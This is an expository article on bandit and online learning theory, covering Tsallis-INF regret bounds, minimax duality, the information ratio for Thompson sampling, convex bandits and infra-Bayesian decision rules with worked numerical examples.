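2. On random losses, the regret is also exactly Σₜ Σₐ Δ(a) E[pₜ(a)]. For any two numbers, the product is at most half the sum of their squares, so C√(pₜ(a)/t) ≤ Δ(a)pₜ(a)/2 + C²/(2Δ(a)t). Summing the first part over rounds and arms gives half the regret. Subtracting that half from both sides and doubling gives a regret of at most C² Σ_{a ≠ a*} (1 + ln T)/Δ(a).

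Orabona proves both bounds with constants that correspond to C = 16, namely 32√((K − 1)T) and 256 Σ (1 + ln T)/Δ(a), assuming that one arm is strictly best. With ten arms and 10,000 rounds, the first bound is 9,600, barely below the maximum possible regret of 10,000. At that length, the theorem is useful for showing how fast regret can grow, but not for estimating its actual size. A later proof by Ito (2021) removes the assumption of a single best arm.

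*A Best-of-Both-Worlds Proof for Tsallis-INF without Fenchel Conjugates* (2025) gives another proof of these guarantees that does not use the convex conjugate. *Last-Iterate Analyses of FTRL with the 1/2-Tsallis Entropy in Stochastic Bandits* (2025) lists other problems to which such guarantees have been extended, including linear bandits; contextual bandits, where the learner sees some information before each choice; and dueling bandits, where it learns only which of two arms did better. *Near-Optimal Regret for Distributed Adversarial Bandits* (2026) studies learners who exchange messages with their neighbors and whose losses for the same arm may differ. The algorithm's regularizer combines Shannon entropy, which EXP3 uses, with Tsallis entropy. The regret bound for adversarial losses is optimal up to logarithmic factors, and the regret on random losses is logarithmic. The best possible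 rate for random losses that differ between learners remains unknown.

Other work seeks algorithms whose regret is small whenever the best arm's total loss, L*, is small. If L* is 100 with K = 10 arms and T = 10,000 rounds, √(KL*) is about 32, while √(KT) is about 316. Gerchinovitz and Lattimore showed in 2016 that no algorithm can improve on the order √(KL*). Earlier algorithms came within logarithmic factors of this bound. *Achieving Minimax-Optimal First-Order and Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret Simultaneously* (Zhang, 2026) removes these factors with a single algorithm. Its regret is of order √(KL*) + K on every sequence and of order Σ (ln T)/Δ(a) on random losses with a single best arm, and it doesn't need to know L* or T.

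Ordinary Tsallis-INF doesn't achieve this because of very unlikely arms. Its stability term contains √pₜ(a) ℓₜ(a)², whereas the learner's expected loss contains pₜ(a) ℓₜ(a). For an arm with a probability of 0.0001 and a loss of 1, the first is a hundred times the second, so the stability term can be large even when the learner loses almost nothing. Zhang makes three changes:

- The learning rate is 1/√(K + the learner's total loss so far), so it falls only when the learner actually loses something.
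- The estimate uses implicit exploration, with an offset of 2η√pₜ(a) in place of a fixed γ.
- The learner does not draw from pₜ directly. It divides every probability by a common number slightly below 1, subtracts 4η√pₜ(a), and sets negative results to 0. It chooses the common number so that the new probabilities sum to 1.

The subtraction lowers the probability of unlikely arms and can temporarily rule them out. Together with the offset, it keeps the combined effect of bias and instability below a small fraction of the learner's own loss. The theorem bounds only the expected regret, and Zhang leaves a high-probability bound for single runs to future work.

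## When does the worst case equal the worst prior?

A regret bound that holds on every table of losses also holds on average under every prior. Conversely, under mild conditions, if for every prior some learner has Bayesian regret at most B, possibly a different one for each prior, then a single learner has regret at most B on every table. Researchers call this minimax duality.

Write ℓ for a table of losses, P for a prior over such tables, and R and BR for expected regret and Bayesian regret, as before. The minimax theorem for regret is the equation

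min over π of max over ℓ of R(π, ℓ) = max over P of min over π of BR(π, P).

On the left, the learner commits to a strategy and the environment then picks the worst table for it. On the right, the environment commits to a prior and the learner then picks the best strategy for that prior. A prior that attains the maximum on the right is called a least favorable prior.

### One round with two arms

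Suppose there is one round and one of two arms is bad. The bad arm has a loss of 1 and the other has a loss of 0. If the learner plays arm 1 with probability p, its expected regret is p when arm 1 is bad and 1 − p when arm 2 is bad. The larger of these numbers is smallest at p = 1/2, so the left side of the equation is 1/2.

On the right side, the prior gives arm 1 a probability w of being bad. The learner knows w and plays the arm that is less likely to be bad, so its regret is the smaller of w and 1 − w. This is largest at w = 1/2, so the right side is also 1/2, and under the least favorable prior each arm is equally likely to be bad.

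Under the fair coin every learner has a regret of 1/2, including one that always plays arm 1. But that learner has a regret of 1 if arm 1 is bad. So a best response to the least favorable prior can still do badly in the worst case.

### Proving the equation

The right side of the equation is always at most the left side, M(T). The learner with the smallest worst-case regret has regret at most M(T) on every table, so its Bayesian regret, which is an average over tables, is at most M(T) under every prior. The best learner for each prior does at least as well under that prior.

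This half gives lower bounds, because any prior under which every learner does badly limits what a learner can guarantee. Auer and colleagues' lower bound of √(KT)/20 comes from such a prior. *Bayesian Algorithms for Adversarial Online Learning* (2025) calls an environment "equalizing" if the learner's expected regret is the same whatever the learner does. Fair coin losses are an example. With full information, ten arms and 10,000 rounds, they force an expected regret of about 77, while exponential weights guarantees at most 107. The Bayesian regret under the least favorable prior is therefore between 77 and 107.

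For the other half, suppose first that every loss is 0 or 1. With two arms and two rounds, there are 16 tables. A learner with bandit feedback has eight deterministic strategies, because it picks an arm for round 1 and then a round 2 arm for each of the two losses it might see. The game is a matrix of regrets with a row for each strategy and a column for each table. A randomizing learner is a mixture of rows, and a prior is a mixture of columns. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the optimal expected regret is the same whichever side commits to its mixture first.

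In this game both sides of the equation are again 1/2. The learner can guarantee 1/2 by choosing its first arm with a coin toss, then staying with that arm after a loss of 0 and switching after a loss of 1. The environment can force 1/2 by tossing a coin to decide which arm has a loss of 1 in round 1 and giving both arms a loss of 0 in round 2.

Allowing losses between 0 and 1, rather than only 0 or 1, does not make the game harder. A learner that sees a loss of 0.3 can record it as a 1 with probability 0.3 and as a 0 otherwise. This rounding leaves the learner's expected loss unchanged and cannot raise the best arm's expected total loss. The learner's regret on the original table is therefore at most its average regret on the rounded ones.

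Lattimore and Szepesvári (2019), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Minimax Regret in Partial Monitoring*, proved the equation for any kind of feedback and any set of possible losses in [0,1], assuming only finitely many arms and an oblivious adversary. Their priors each cover finitely many tables, and the maximum over priors becomes a supremum, which priors may approach without reaching. The proof treats a randomizing learner as a mixture of deterministic strategies and shows that the set of these mixtures is compact, which roughly means that it contains its own limits. It then applies Sion's 1958 minimax theorem, which covers many infinite games where one side's set of strategies is compact. Bayesian regret meets the theorem's other conditions because it is linear in both the mixture and the prior.

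The equation can fail when there are infinitely many arms. Suppose the learner and the environment each pick a positive whole number, and the learner loses 1 if its number is smaller and 0 otherwise. Whatever the learner's strategy, the environment can pick a number so large that the learner's number is almost certainly smaller, so the worst-case regret is 1. But whatever the prior, the learner can pick a number so large that the environment's number almost certainly doesn't exceed it, so the right side is 0.

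### Priors over whole tables

The priors in the theorem are distributions over entire tables, so the losses in one round may depend on those in any other round. Statisticians usually work with a smaller class of priors, under which each arm's losses come from a fixed but unknown distribution. A bound that holds for every prior in this smaller class does not imply the same bound for the adversarial game.

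For example, take two arms and 10,000 rounds. A learner alternates between the arms for 1,000 rounds, then plays the one with the lower average loss for the other 9,000. If each arm has a fixed distribution, the learner's expected regret is below 600 whatever the distributions are, so its Bayesian regret is also below 600 under every prior over them. But suppose arm 1 has a loss of 0 in each of the first 1,000 rounds and 1 in each round afterwards, and arm 2 has the opposite losses. The learner settles on arm 1 and loses 9,500 in total. Always playing arm 2 would have lost 1,000, so the learner's regret is 8,500.

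Duality holds for many families of environments, as long as the worst case and the priors refer to the same family. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Nonstationary Bandit Learning* (2023) proves it for families in which the arms' reward distributions change over time and only finitely many outcomes are possible. According to *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making* (2021), it holds for general classes of models essentially whenever Sion's theorem applies. *Information-Theoretic Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning based on Duality* (2024) applies duality to problems where the learner's choices also affect the situations it faces later.

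Some researchers have computed least favorable priors for the smaller class. According to *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning* (2023), when two arms have fixed success rates, the best learner's Bayesian regret seems to be largest when both arms have the same prior. Like the fair coin in the one-round game, such a prior gives the learner no initial reason to favor either arm.

### The information ratio

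Duality reduces finding a worst-case bound to finding a Bayesian bound that holds for every prior. The main tool for this is the information ratio, which Russo and Van Roy introduced in 2014.

Fix a prior over tables. Let A* be the arm with the smallest total loss over the whole game, which is random because the table is random. Let pₜ(a) be the posterior probability, before round t, that A* is arm a. The information gain in round t is the expected Kullback-Leibler divergence of pₜ₊₁ from pₜ, which measures how much the learner's observation tells it about A*. The information ratio is

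(expected regret in round t)² / (expected information gain in round t).

If this ratio is small, the learner either loses little in the round or learns a lot about which arm is best. If it is at most Γ in every round, a bound on Bayesian regret follows.

1. The expected regret in a round is at most the square root of Γ times the information gain.

2. The expected information gains over the whole game add up to at most ln K, because each equals the expected drop in the entropy of A*. The entropy starts at ln K or less and never falls below 0.

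3. A sum of T square roots is at most the square root of T times the sum of the numbers under the roots. The Bayesian regret is therefore at most √(ΓT ln K).

In the one-round game with a fair coin, the regret is 1/2. The learner can infer from its loss which arm was bad, so the information gain is ln 2, or about 0.69. The ratio of squared regret to information gain is 0.25/0.69 = 0.36, and the bound is √(0.36 × 0.69) = 0.5, which equals the regret.

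Thompson sampling draws its arm from pₜ. With bandit feedback, its information ratio is at most K/2 under every prior. To see why, let d(a) be how much arm a's expected loss in round t falls when we learn that a is the best arm.

1. The arm played and A* have the same distribution, so the expected regret in the round is Σₐ pₜ(a) d(a).

2. The learner plays arm a with probability pₜ(a), and a is the best arm with probability pₜ(a). In the case where both happen, Pinsker's inequality shows that the information gain is at least 2d(a)² on average. The total gain is therefore at least 2 Σₐ pₜ(a)² d(a)².

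3. The square of a sum of K numbers is at most K times the sum of their squares. The squared regret is therefore at most K/2 times the information gain.

The Bayesian regret of Thompson sampling is then at most √(½KT ln K). For ten arms and 10,000 rounds this bound is 339, half the bound of 679 for EXP3. The proof does not assume that rounds resemble one another. Russo and Van Roy stated their analysis for rounds drawn independently from one distribution, and Bubeck, Koren and colleagues (2015), in *Bandit Convex Optimization*, noted that it extends almost unchanged to arbitrary priors over sequences.

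With full information, the ratio is at most 1/2 for any number of arms. The expected regret in a round is at most the expected amount of probability that moves between arms when the posterior changes, and Pinsker's inequality bounds this by the square root of half the information gain. This gives a regret bound of √((T/2) ln K), the same as for exponential weights. With bandit feedback, the bound on the ratio is K times as large, so the regret bound is √K times as large.

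Lattimore and Szepesvári replaced the Kullback-Leibler divergence in the information ratio with the Bregman divergence of any regularizer F. The bound on Bayesian regret becomes √(ΓRT), where R is the range of F and Γ is an upper bound on the new ratio. For the Tsallis entropy from the previous section, Γ = √K and R = 2√K, so the Bayesian regret of Thompson sampling is at most √(2KT) under every prior.

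Thompson sampling's information ratio can be large under other kinds of feedback. Suppose a fair coin decides which of two arms always loses 1 and which always loses 0, and the learner sees nothing when it plays either. A third arm always loses 1 but shows the learner which of the other two is bad. Thompson sampling never plays the third arm, because it can never be the best, so the algorithm keeps guessing and has a regret of T/2. Information-directed sampling, another algorithm by Russo and Van Roy, chooses the arm probabilities in each round to minimize the information ratio. It plays the third arm in round 1 and the good arm from then on, for a total regret of 1.

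### Existence without an algorithm

Thompson sampling has Bayesian regret at most √(2KT) under every prior, so by duality some learner has regret at most √(2KT) on every table. When Lattimore and Szepesvári published this bound, the best known bound for an actual algorithm was √(8KT), twice as large.

The argument does not identify that learner. Thompson sampling is a different strategy for each prior, and its guarantee is an average over tables drawn from that prior. Finding the least favorable prior would not identify the learner, because a best response to that prior may be a strategy like always playing arm 1. Solving the whole matrix game would work in principle, but with bandit feedback, two arms and ten rounds, the matrix has 2^1023 rows and 2^20 columns.

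### From mirror descent to Thompson sampling

The bounds from the information ratio look very similar to those for mirror descent. Zimmert and Lattimore explained why by showing, as mentioned earlier, that the mirror descent bound also holds for the Bayesian regret of Thompson sampling. Their proof replaces the mirror descent update with a posterior update. The usual importance-weighted loss estimate, ℓ̂ₜ, appears only in the proof.

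1. The estimate is unbiased, so the expected regret in round t is the average of ℓ̂ₜ·pₜ − ℓ̂ₜ(A*).

2. After the learner has seen its loss, it can calculate ℓ̂ₜ, and the distribution of A* is then pₜ₊₁. The average of ℓ̂ₜ(A*) is therefore the average of ℓ̂ₜ·pₜ₊₁, and the expected regret is the average of ℓ̂ₜ·(pₜ − pₜ₊₁).

3. Let q be the point to which mirror descent would move from pₜ. By definition, q minimizes ℓ̂ₜ·q + D_F(q, pₜ)/η, so putting pₜ₊₁ in place of q cannot give a smaller value. Rearranging gives

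ℓ̂ₜ·(pₜ − pₜ₊₁) ≤ [ℓ̂ₜ·(pₜ − q) − D_F(q, pₜ)/η] + D_F(pₜ₊₁, pₜ)/η.

4. The bracket is the stability term of mirror descent. The expected value of pₜ₊₁ is pₜ, so the tangent term in the divergence averages to zero, and the expected divergence equals the expected increase in F. Over the whole game these increases add up to at most R.

The Bayesian regret is therefore at most R/η plus the sum of the stability terms, for every F and η.

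In the one-round game with a fair coin, suppose the learner draws arm 1. If it loses 1, the estimate is (2, 0) and the posterior for the best arm moves from (1/2, 1/2) to (0, 1), so the expression in step 2 is 1. If it loses 0, the estimate is (0, 0) and the expression is 0. The average is 1/2, which is the correct regret.

The result lets us apply known mirror descent calculations to Thompson sampling, though it adds no new bound for mirror descent, whose worst-case guarantee already covers every prior. For example, if the stability term is at most ηS/2, the expected regret of Thompson sampling in a round is at most ηS/2 + D/η, where D is the expected divergence in step 4. Choosing the best η for that round gives √(2SD), so the information ratio is at most 2S. For EXP3's regularizer, S is K, so the bound on the ratio is 2K. The direct calculation gave K/2, which is four times smaller and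 halves the regret bound. Zimmert and Lattimore traced this factor of two to the importance-weighted estimate and removed it for Tsallis entropy by subtracting 1/2 from the observed loss, as described in the previous section.

### From the information ratio to explicit algorithms

Zimmert and Lattimore left open whether one could go the other way and use the information ratio to construct mirror descent algorithms. Lattimore and György solved this a year later. In their algorithm, mirror descent supplies a point qₜ in each round. The learner then chooses the probabilities with which it draws its arm, together with a rule for turning the loss it sees into an estimate of all the losses. It chooses both so as to minimize the sum of three costs for the worst possible losses and the worst possible best arm:

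- the extra loss from drawing its arm from other probabilities than qₜ
- the bias of the estimate
- the stability term of mirror descent

If this sum is at most Λ in every round, the regret on every table is at most R/η + TΛ.

The proof bounds Λ by applying Sion's theorem to a single round instead of the whole game, so the environment can be assumed to commit first to a distribution over the losses and the best arm. The learner can then calculate the posterior for the best arm given each loss it might see, and choose its estimate so that the mirror descent step from qₜ lands on that posterior. Then the sum of the three terms in Λ is at most the expected regret in the round minus D/η, where D is the information gain measured by the Bregman divergence. If the information ratio is at most Γ, the regret in that round is at most √(ΓD), and √(ΓD) − D/η is at most Γη/4 for any D. Hence Λ ≤ Γη/4,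 and with the best η the total regret is at most √(ΓRT). This equals the Bayesian bound, but it holds for an explicit algorithm on every table.

The algorithm may still be impractical. An estimation rule assigns a vector to every loss the learner might see, so if the loss can be any number between 0 and 1, the search covers infinitely many variables. When there are finitely many arms and possible outcomes, standard optimization software can solve the problem. For ordinary bandits, Lattimore and György found a rule by hand with the help of a computer algebra program. The learner draws its arm from qₜ. With c(b) = 1/(qₜ(b) + √qₜ(b)), the estimate for arm b is

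[ℓₜ(b) − ½ + (η/8)(1 + c(b))]/qₜ(b) − (η/8)c(b)

if the learner played b, and −(η/8)c(b) otherwise. Its average is ℓₜ(b) plus a constant that is the same for every arm and so has no effect. With Tsallis entropy and η = √(8/T), the regret is at most √(2KT). For ten arms and 10,000 rounds this is 447, compared with 927 for the algorithm of Zimmert and Lattimore, which has the extra term 48K.

*Bayesian Algorithms for Adversarial Online Learning* gets an algorithm another way, by running Thompson sampling with one fixed prior against arbitrary losses. It splits the regret into the prior regret, which the learner would suffer if the prior were correct, and the excess regret, which is the rest. If the environment that the prior describes is equalizing, the prior regret is also a lower bound on every learner's worst-case regret. So if the excess is of the same order as the prior regret on every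 sequence of losses, Thompson sampling with this prior achieves the best possible rate. The hard part is to find such a prior and bound the excess.

### Linear and convex bandits

In a linear bandit, each option is a vector a of d numbers. In round t, the environment picks a loss vector ℓₜ. If the learner plays a, it loses a·ℓₜ and sees only this number. In a road network, for example, the learner may find out how long its trip took but not the delay on each link. The trip time still gives some information about every route that shares a link with the one taken.

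The learner can run exponential weights over all N options and estimate the whole loss vector as

ℓ̂ₜ = Q⁻¹Aₜ(Aₜ·ℓₜ),

where Aₜ is the vector it played and Q is the average of the matrix aaᵀ under its probabilities. The average of ℓ̂ₜ is Q⁻¹Qℓₜ = ℓₜ, so the estimate is unbiased. With K separate arms, it reduces to importance weighting. The average squared estimate, weighted by the learner's probabilities, is at most Σₐ p(a) a·Q⁻¹a, which equals d. In the regret bound, d therefore takes the place of the number of options, and the regret is of order √(dT ln N). The estimates can be negative, so the standard algorithms also mix in some exploration. In a network with ten stages and a choice of two links at each stage, there are 1,024 routes but only 20 links. Over 10,000 rounds, √(dT ln N) is about 1,200, whereas treating each route as an arm would give about 8,400.

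If the learner can choose any point of a d-dimensional convex set, a fine grid over the set has N points, with ln N about d ln T, so the regret is of order d√T up to logarithmic factors. Dani and colleagues proved in 2008 that no algorithm can do better than order d√T for linear losses.

In bandit convex optimization, the losses can be any convex functions with values in [0,1], and the learner sees only the loss at the point it chose. Researchers found it hard to reach √T regret in this setting. In 2005 Flaxman and colleagues estimated slopes from single values and obtained regret of order T^(3/4) when the slopes are bounded, and T^(5/6) in general. On an interval, running a bandit algorithm on a grid gives T^(2/3) up to logarithmic factors. For a million rounds, T^(3/4) is about 32,000, T^(5/6) is 100,000 and T^(2/3) is 10,000, while √T is 1,000.

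Bubeck and colleagues used duality to prove the first bound of order √T ln T for arbitrary convex losses on an interval. Their proof relies on the fact that, with convex losses, the learner can learn about a good point by playing other points. Without convexity, the prior could be that one random point has loss 0 in every round and every other point has loss 1. The learner would almost surely never find the good point, so its regret would be T. Convexity rules out this prior. If one convex function falls below the minimum of another at some point x, the two functions must also differ substantially between x and the other function's minimizer. For a variant of Thompson sampling on a grid, this makes the information ratio grow only logarithmically with the number of grid points, so a fine grid adds little to the regret bound.

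Algorithms with the same dependence on T came later. The table follows Lattimore's book on the subject and leaves out constants and logarithmic factors.

| Result | Regret | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Bubeck and colleagues, 2015, one dimension | √T | None |
| Bubeck, Lee and Eldan, 2017 | d^10.5 √T | Polynomial time, but nearly impossible to implement |
| Lattimore, 2020 | d^2.5 √T | None |
| Lattimore and György, 2020 | d^2.5 √T | Explicit, but with no known efficient version |
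| Fokkema and colleagues, 2024 | d^2.5 √T | Efficient, if the convex set is suitably rounded |

The power of d matters in practice because regret can never exceed T. For d = 10, ignoring constants, a bound of d^10.5 √T is informative only once T exceeds 10^21, while a bound of d^2.5 √T is informative once T exceeds 100,000. In one dimension, the 2017 algorithm simplifies and is reasonably practical.

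These were the best known rates for adversarial losses as of December 2024, the date of the book's draft. If the loss function is the same in every round and the learner observes its values with random noise, the best known rate was d^1.5 √T for sets in a suitable position. The best known lower bound for general convex losses was still the d√T that Dani and colleagues had proved with linear losses. Lattimore asks whether linear functions can be the hardest case in such a large class. Intuition from the full-information setting suggests they could be, because curvature in the losses always helps the learner there. But curvature can also make learning harder with bandit feedback, so the question remains open.

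## How does an infra-Bayesian decision rule combine a prior with pessimism?

An infra-Bayesian learner averages over its hypotheses using a prior, and it assumes the worst about whatever each hypothesis leaves open.

### Hypotheses that are true but incomplete

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, who writes as Diffractor, proposed the approach in 2020 in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*. They wanted a theory of learning that does not need realizability, the assumption that one of the learner's hypotheses describes the world exactly. This assumption fails because the world contains the learner, and may contain other agents more complex than the learner, so the learner cannot compute an exact description of it. Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, calls the setting without realizability the most realistic, given how complex the real world is.

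Kosoy and Appel suggest that a learner who cannot learn the whole environment can still learn some property of it. Their example is a sequence in which every other bit is 0.

Suppose a learner guesses one bit per round and earns 1 for each correct guess. The bits in even rounds are always 0, and the bits in odd rounds come from a process too complicated for the learner to model. Every hypothesis that gives exact probabilities for all the bits may be false. But the hypothesis that the even bits are 0 is true, and the learner can act on it by guessing 0 in even rounds and tossing a coin in odd rounds. It then earns 3T/4 on average over T rounds, whatever the odd bits are.

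### Credal sets and lower expectations

A credal set is a closed convex set of probability distributions, any of which may govern the outcome. "Closed" means the set contains its limits. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) traces the name to the philosopher Isaac Levi and the general theory to the statistician Peter Walley.

For example, an urn holds 100 balls, all red or black, and at most 25 are red. The credal set contains every distribution that gives red a probability between 0 and 0.25. The learner has Knightian uncertainty about the number of red balls, which means it assigns no probabilities to the possible values.

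The lower expectation of a reward is its smallest expected value over the credal set. Ordinary expectations always add, but the lower expectation of two bets held together can exceed the sum of their separate lower expectations. A bet that pays 1 if a ball drawn from the urn is black has a lower expectation of 0.75, and a bet that pays 1 if it is red has a lower expectation of 0. These sum to 0.75, yet someone who holds both bets receives 1 for certain. The sum is too low because the worst case for the bet on black is 25 red balls and the worst case for the bet on red is no red balls, and the urn cannot be in both states at once.

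Requiring the set to be convex does not change its worst-case expected reward. The expected reward under a mixture of two distributions lies between the expected rewards under each, so adding mixtures to the set never lowers the worst case.

A credal set with one member is an ordinary probability distribution, and one that contains every distribution places no restriction on the environment. Many useful cases lie in between, such as smoothed online learning. There, an adversary picks a distribution in each round but cannot make any outcome more than 1/σ times as likely as under a fixed base distribution. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* points out that the distributions available to this adversary form a credal set. If the base distribution has ten equally likely outcomes and σ = 1/2, no outcome can have a probability above 0.2. The lower expectation of a reward is then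 its average over the five outcomes where it is lowest.

An imprecise hypothesis assigns a credal set to each arm. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2025) gives the example of a learner that sets the traffic lights in a small city. The residents make a steady number of leisure trips on average, but the split between the beach and the cinema depends on the weather, the films and the traffic lights. In this example, a hypothesis fixes the expected total number of trips but not the split.

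In Kosoy's model, the distribution may change from round to round within the credal set and may depend on everything that has happened so far. A Bayesian who is uncertain about an arm's fixed success rate, somewhere between 0.45 and 0.55, can learn it from enough plays, whereas if the arm's credal set covers that range, a thousand plays averaging 0.5 can't be used to predict where in the range the next round's rate will be.

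### Averaging hypotheses or taking their union

Let w(i) be the prior probability of hypothesis i. The infra-Bayesian value of an arm is

V(a) = Σᵢ w(i) · (lower expectation of arm a's reward under hypothesis i),

and the learner plays the arm with the highest value. The table applies this rule and two alternatives to three arms and two hypotheses. The ranges show which expected rewards each hypothesis allows.

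| | H1 (prior 0.8) | H2 (prior 0.2) | Average of midpoints | Prior-weighted worst case | Overall worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm A | 0.2 to 1.0 | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.52 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Arm B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Arm C | 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.1 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.10 |

Each rule chooses a different arm. A Bayesian needs a single number for each range. A Bayesian who uses the midpoints values arm A at 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.52 and chooses it. But one who put arm A's reward under H1 at 0.4 instead of 0.6 would value it at 0.36 and choose C.

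The infra-Bayesian rule takes the lowest value in each range and averages these values, weighted by the prior. Arm C is worth 0.8 × 0.45 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.38, the highest value of any arm. Arm A does badly because its reward under H1 can be as low as 0.2.

The third rule ignores the prior and scores each arm by the lowest reward that either hypothesis allows. Only arm B guarantees more than 0.1, so it ranks first, even if H2 has a prior probability of one in a million. The infra-Bayesian rule ranks arm B above arm C only if the prior probability of H1 is below 4/7, or about 0.57.

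We can describe the last two rules as games against an opponent, whom Kosoy and Appel call Murphy. Under the infra-Bayesian rule, a hypothesis is drawn from the prior, and Murphy then picks the worst distribution it allows. Under the overall worst case, Murphy picks the hypothesis too.

The two rules correspond to two ways of combining sets of distributions, which *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) calls classical and Knightian mixtures. A classical mixture contains every prior-weighted average of one distribution from each hypothesis's set. For arm C, it gives the range from 0.38 to 0.46. A Knightian mixture is the union of the sets, without prior weights. For arm C, the union contains 0.1 and everything from 0.45 to 0.55, and making it convex fills the gap.

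A learner can nest the two operations. For example, it can use weights where it has evidence, such as about which of two drugs usually works better, and a union where it has none, such as about how a rival will respond.

Whether randomizing helps depends on when Murphy moves. As in the earlier one-round game with two arms, a coin toss guarantees an expected reward of 0.5 if Murphy must choose before the toss which arm gives a reward of 1 and which gives 0. In Kosoy's bandit model, the distribution may depend on the arm the learner has just played, so the toss guarantees nothing. Kosoy and Appel treat randomizing as an action that uses a random number generator in the environment. They do not assume that the generator is fair or that other agents cannot read it.

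### Why updating requires an offset

When the learner observes something, it could condition every distribution in a credal set on the observation. Kosoy and Appel use a coin example to show that this can make the learner abandon a good plan.

A learner sees the result of a fair coin flip and says "heads" or "tails". In the environment COPY, it earns 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In the environment REVERSE HEADS, it earns 0.5 after tails whatever it says, but after heads it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". The learner has four deterministic plans and Knightian uncertainty about which environment it faces.

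| Says after heads | Says after tails | Average reward in COPY | Average reward in REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "tails" | "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| "heads" | "tails" | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "heads" | "heads" | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "tails" | "heads" | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |

The best plan is to say "tails" every time. Suppose the coin lands heads. Both environments gave heads a probability of 1/2, so conditioning on it favors neither. Saying "heads" now earns 1 in COPY and 0 in REVERSE HEADS, while saying "tails" earns 0 in COPY and 1 in REVERSE HEADS. Both answers have a lower expectation of 0, so the learner no longer has a reason to follow its plan, although nothing unexpected has happened.

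Conditioning discards what the plan would have earned if the coin had landed tails. That branch contributed ½ × 1 = 0.5 to the plan's average reward in COPY and ½ × 0.5 = 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. If the learner keeps these amounts and also keeps the probability of 1/2 for heads, the options after heads have the following values:

- Saying "heads" is worth ½ × 1 + 0.5 = 1 in COPY and ½ × 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS, so its worst case is 0.25.
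- Saying "tails" is worth ½ × 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 in COPY and ½ × 1 + 0.25 = 0.75 in REVERSE HEADS, so its worst case is 0.5.

These are the numbers in the first two rows of the table, so the learner says "tails" as planned. The amounts to keep depend on the plan, and would be 0 and 0.25 if the learner had planned to say "heads" after tails. The worst case would then be 0.25 for saying "heads" and 0 for saying "tails", so the learner should say "heads".

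So after an observation, each member of the set consists of a probability distribution μ over what can still happen, a scale λ and an offset b, neither of them negative. This pair (λμ, b) gives a reward function f the value

λ E_μ[f] + b.

An infradistribution is a closed convex set of such pairs, and its lower expectation is the smallest value that any of its pairs gives. It must also satisfy a normalization condition, which requires a reward that is always 0 to have a lower expectation of 0 and a reward that is always 1 to have a lower expectation of 1. A credal set is the special case in which every pair has λ = 1 and b = 0.

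The update has three steps.

1. In each pair, keep only the part of λμ that agrees with the observation.
2. Add to the offset the average reward that the plan would have earned, under λμ, in the branches that the observation ruled out.
3. Compute the lower expectations of the constant rewards 0 and 1 with the new pairs. Subtract the first from every offset, then divide all scales and offsets by the difference between the two.

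In the coin example, the pairs after step 2 have scale ½ and offsets of 0.5 for COPY and 0.25 for REVERSE HEADS. The lower expectation is 0.25 for the constant reward 0 and 0.75 for the constant reward 1. Step 3 therefore subtracts 0.25 and divides by the difference, 0.5, which gives both environments a scale of 1, COPY an offset of 0.5 and REVERSE HEADS an offset of 0. The set is no longer a credal set. Saying "tails" is worth 0.5 and saying "heads" is worth 0. Rescaling never changes the ranking of the options.

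Step 3 fails if the two lower expectations are equal. Then nothing the learner does after the observation can improve its worst case. Bayes' rule fails similarly when an observation has probability 0.

Before the rescaling, the update is linear in the pairs, so it turns straight lines into straight lines and creates no new corners. Aryal and colleagues' implementation therefore stores and updates only the corners of the set that can determine a lower expectation.

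### When the update is Bayes' rule

If the infradistribution contains a single probability distribution, the update is ordinary conditioning. Step 2 adds the same offset whatever the learner does next, and step 3 subtracts it. The difference in step 3 is the probability of the observation, so dividing by it gives the conditional distribution. A prior over hypotheses that each give exact probabilities averages to a single distribution, so the update is then Bayes' rule.

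Aryal and colleagues checked this in four two-armed bandit problems with rewards of 0 or 1. They gave a Bayesian agent and an infra-Bayesian agent the same hypotheses and random numbers, with no Knightian uncertainty in either agent. The two agents' regret curves were identical.

With a prior over imprecise hypotheses, the learner updates each hypothesis separately and multiplies its prior weight by its difference from step 3, because the value of a prior-weighted mixture is the weighted sum of the hypotheses' values. The difference measures how much the learner's worst case under that hypothesis still depends on what it does, which need not equal a probability. If the learner's actions no longer affect its worst case under a hypothesis, that hypothesis's weight becomes zero.

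The offsets can change a decision. Suppose the learner has the three arms from the table above, arm C gives a reward of either 0 or 1, and the learner plays C twice and receives 0 both times. The probability of two zeros is between 0.45² = 0.2025 and 0.55² = 0.3025 under H1, and 0.81 under H2. The next table shows the learner's choice for one further round under two extreme assumptions about the branches in which arm C gave a reward of 1 at least once.

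| Reward in the branches that did not happen | Probability used for H1 | New weight of H1 | Value of arm C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2025 | 0.50 | 0.275 | B |
| 1 | 0.3025 | 0.60 | 0.310 | C |

If the other branches are worth nothing, Murphy makes them as likely as H1 allows, so the learner uses the lowest probability that H1 allows for its observation. If the other branches are worth 1, Murphy makes them as unlikely as possible, so the learner uses the highest. A Bayesian can ignore the branches that did not happen because exact probabilities leave Murphy no range to choose from.

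### Infradistributions as concave functions

Kosoy and Appel's sequence also proves a duality theorem that describes infradistributions without using sets. Let h(f) be the lower expectation of a reward function f. With finitely many outcomes, f is a list of numbers, one for each outcome. Each pair (λμ, b) gives a value that is a linear function of f plus a constant, and h(f) is the minimum of these values. A minimum of such functions is concave, so the graph of h never falls below the line segment joining any two of its points.

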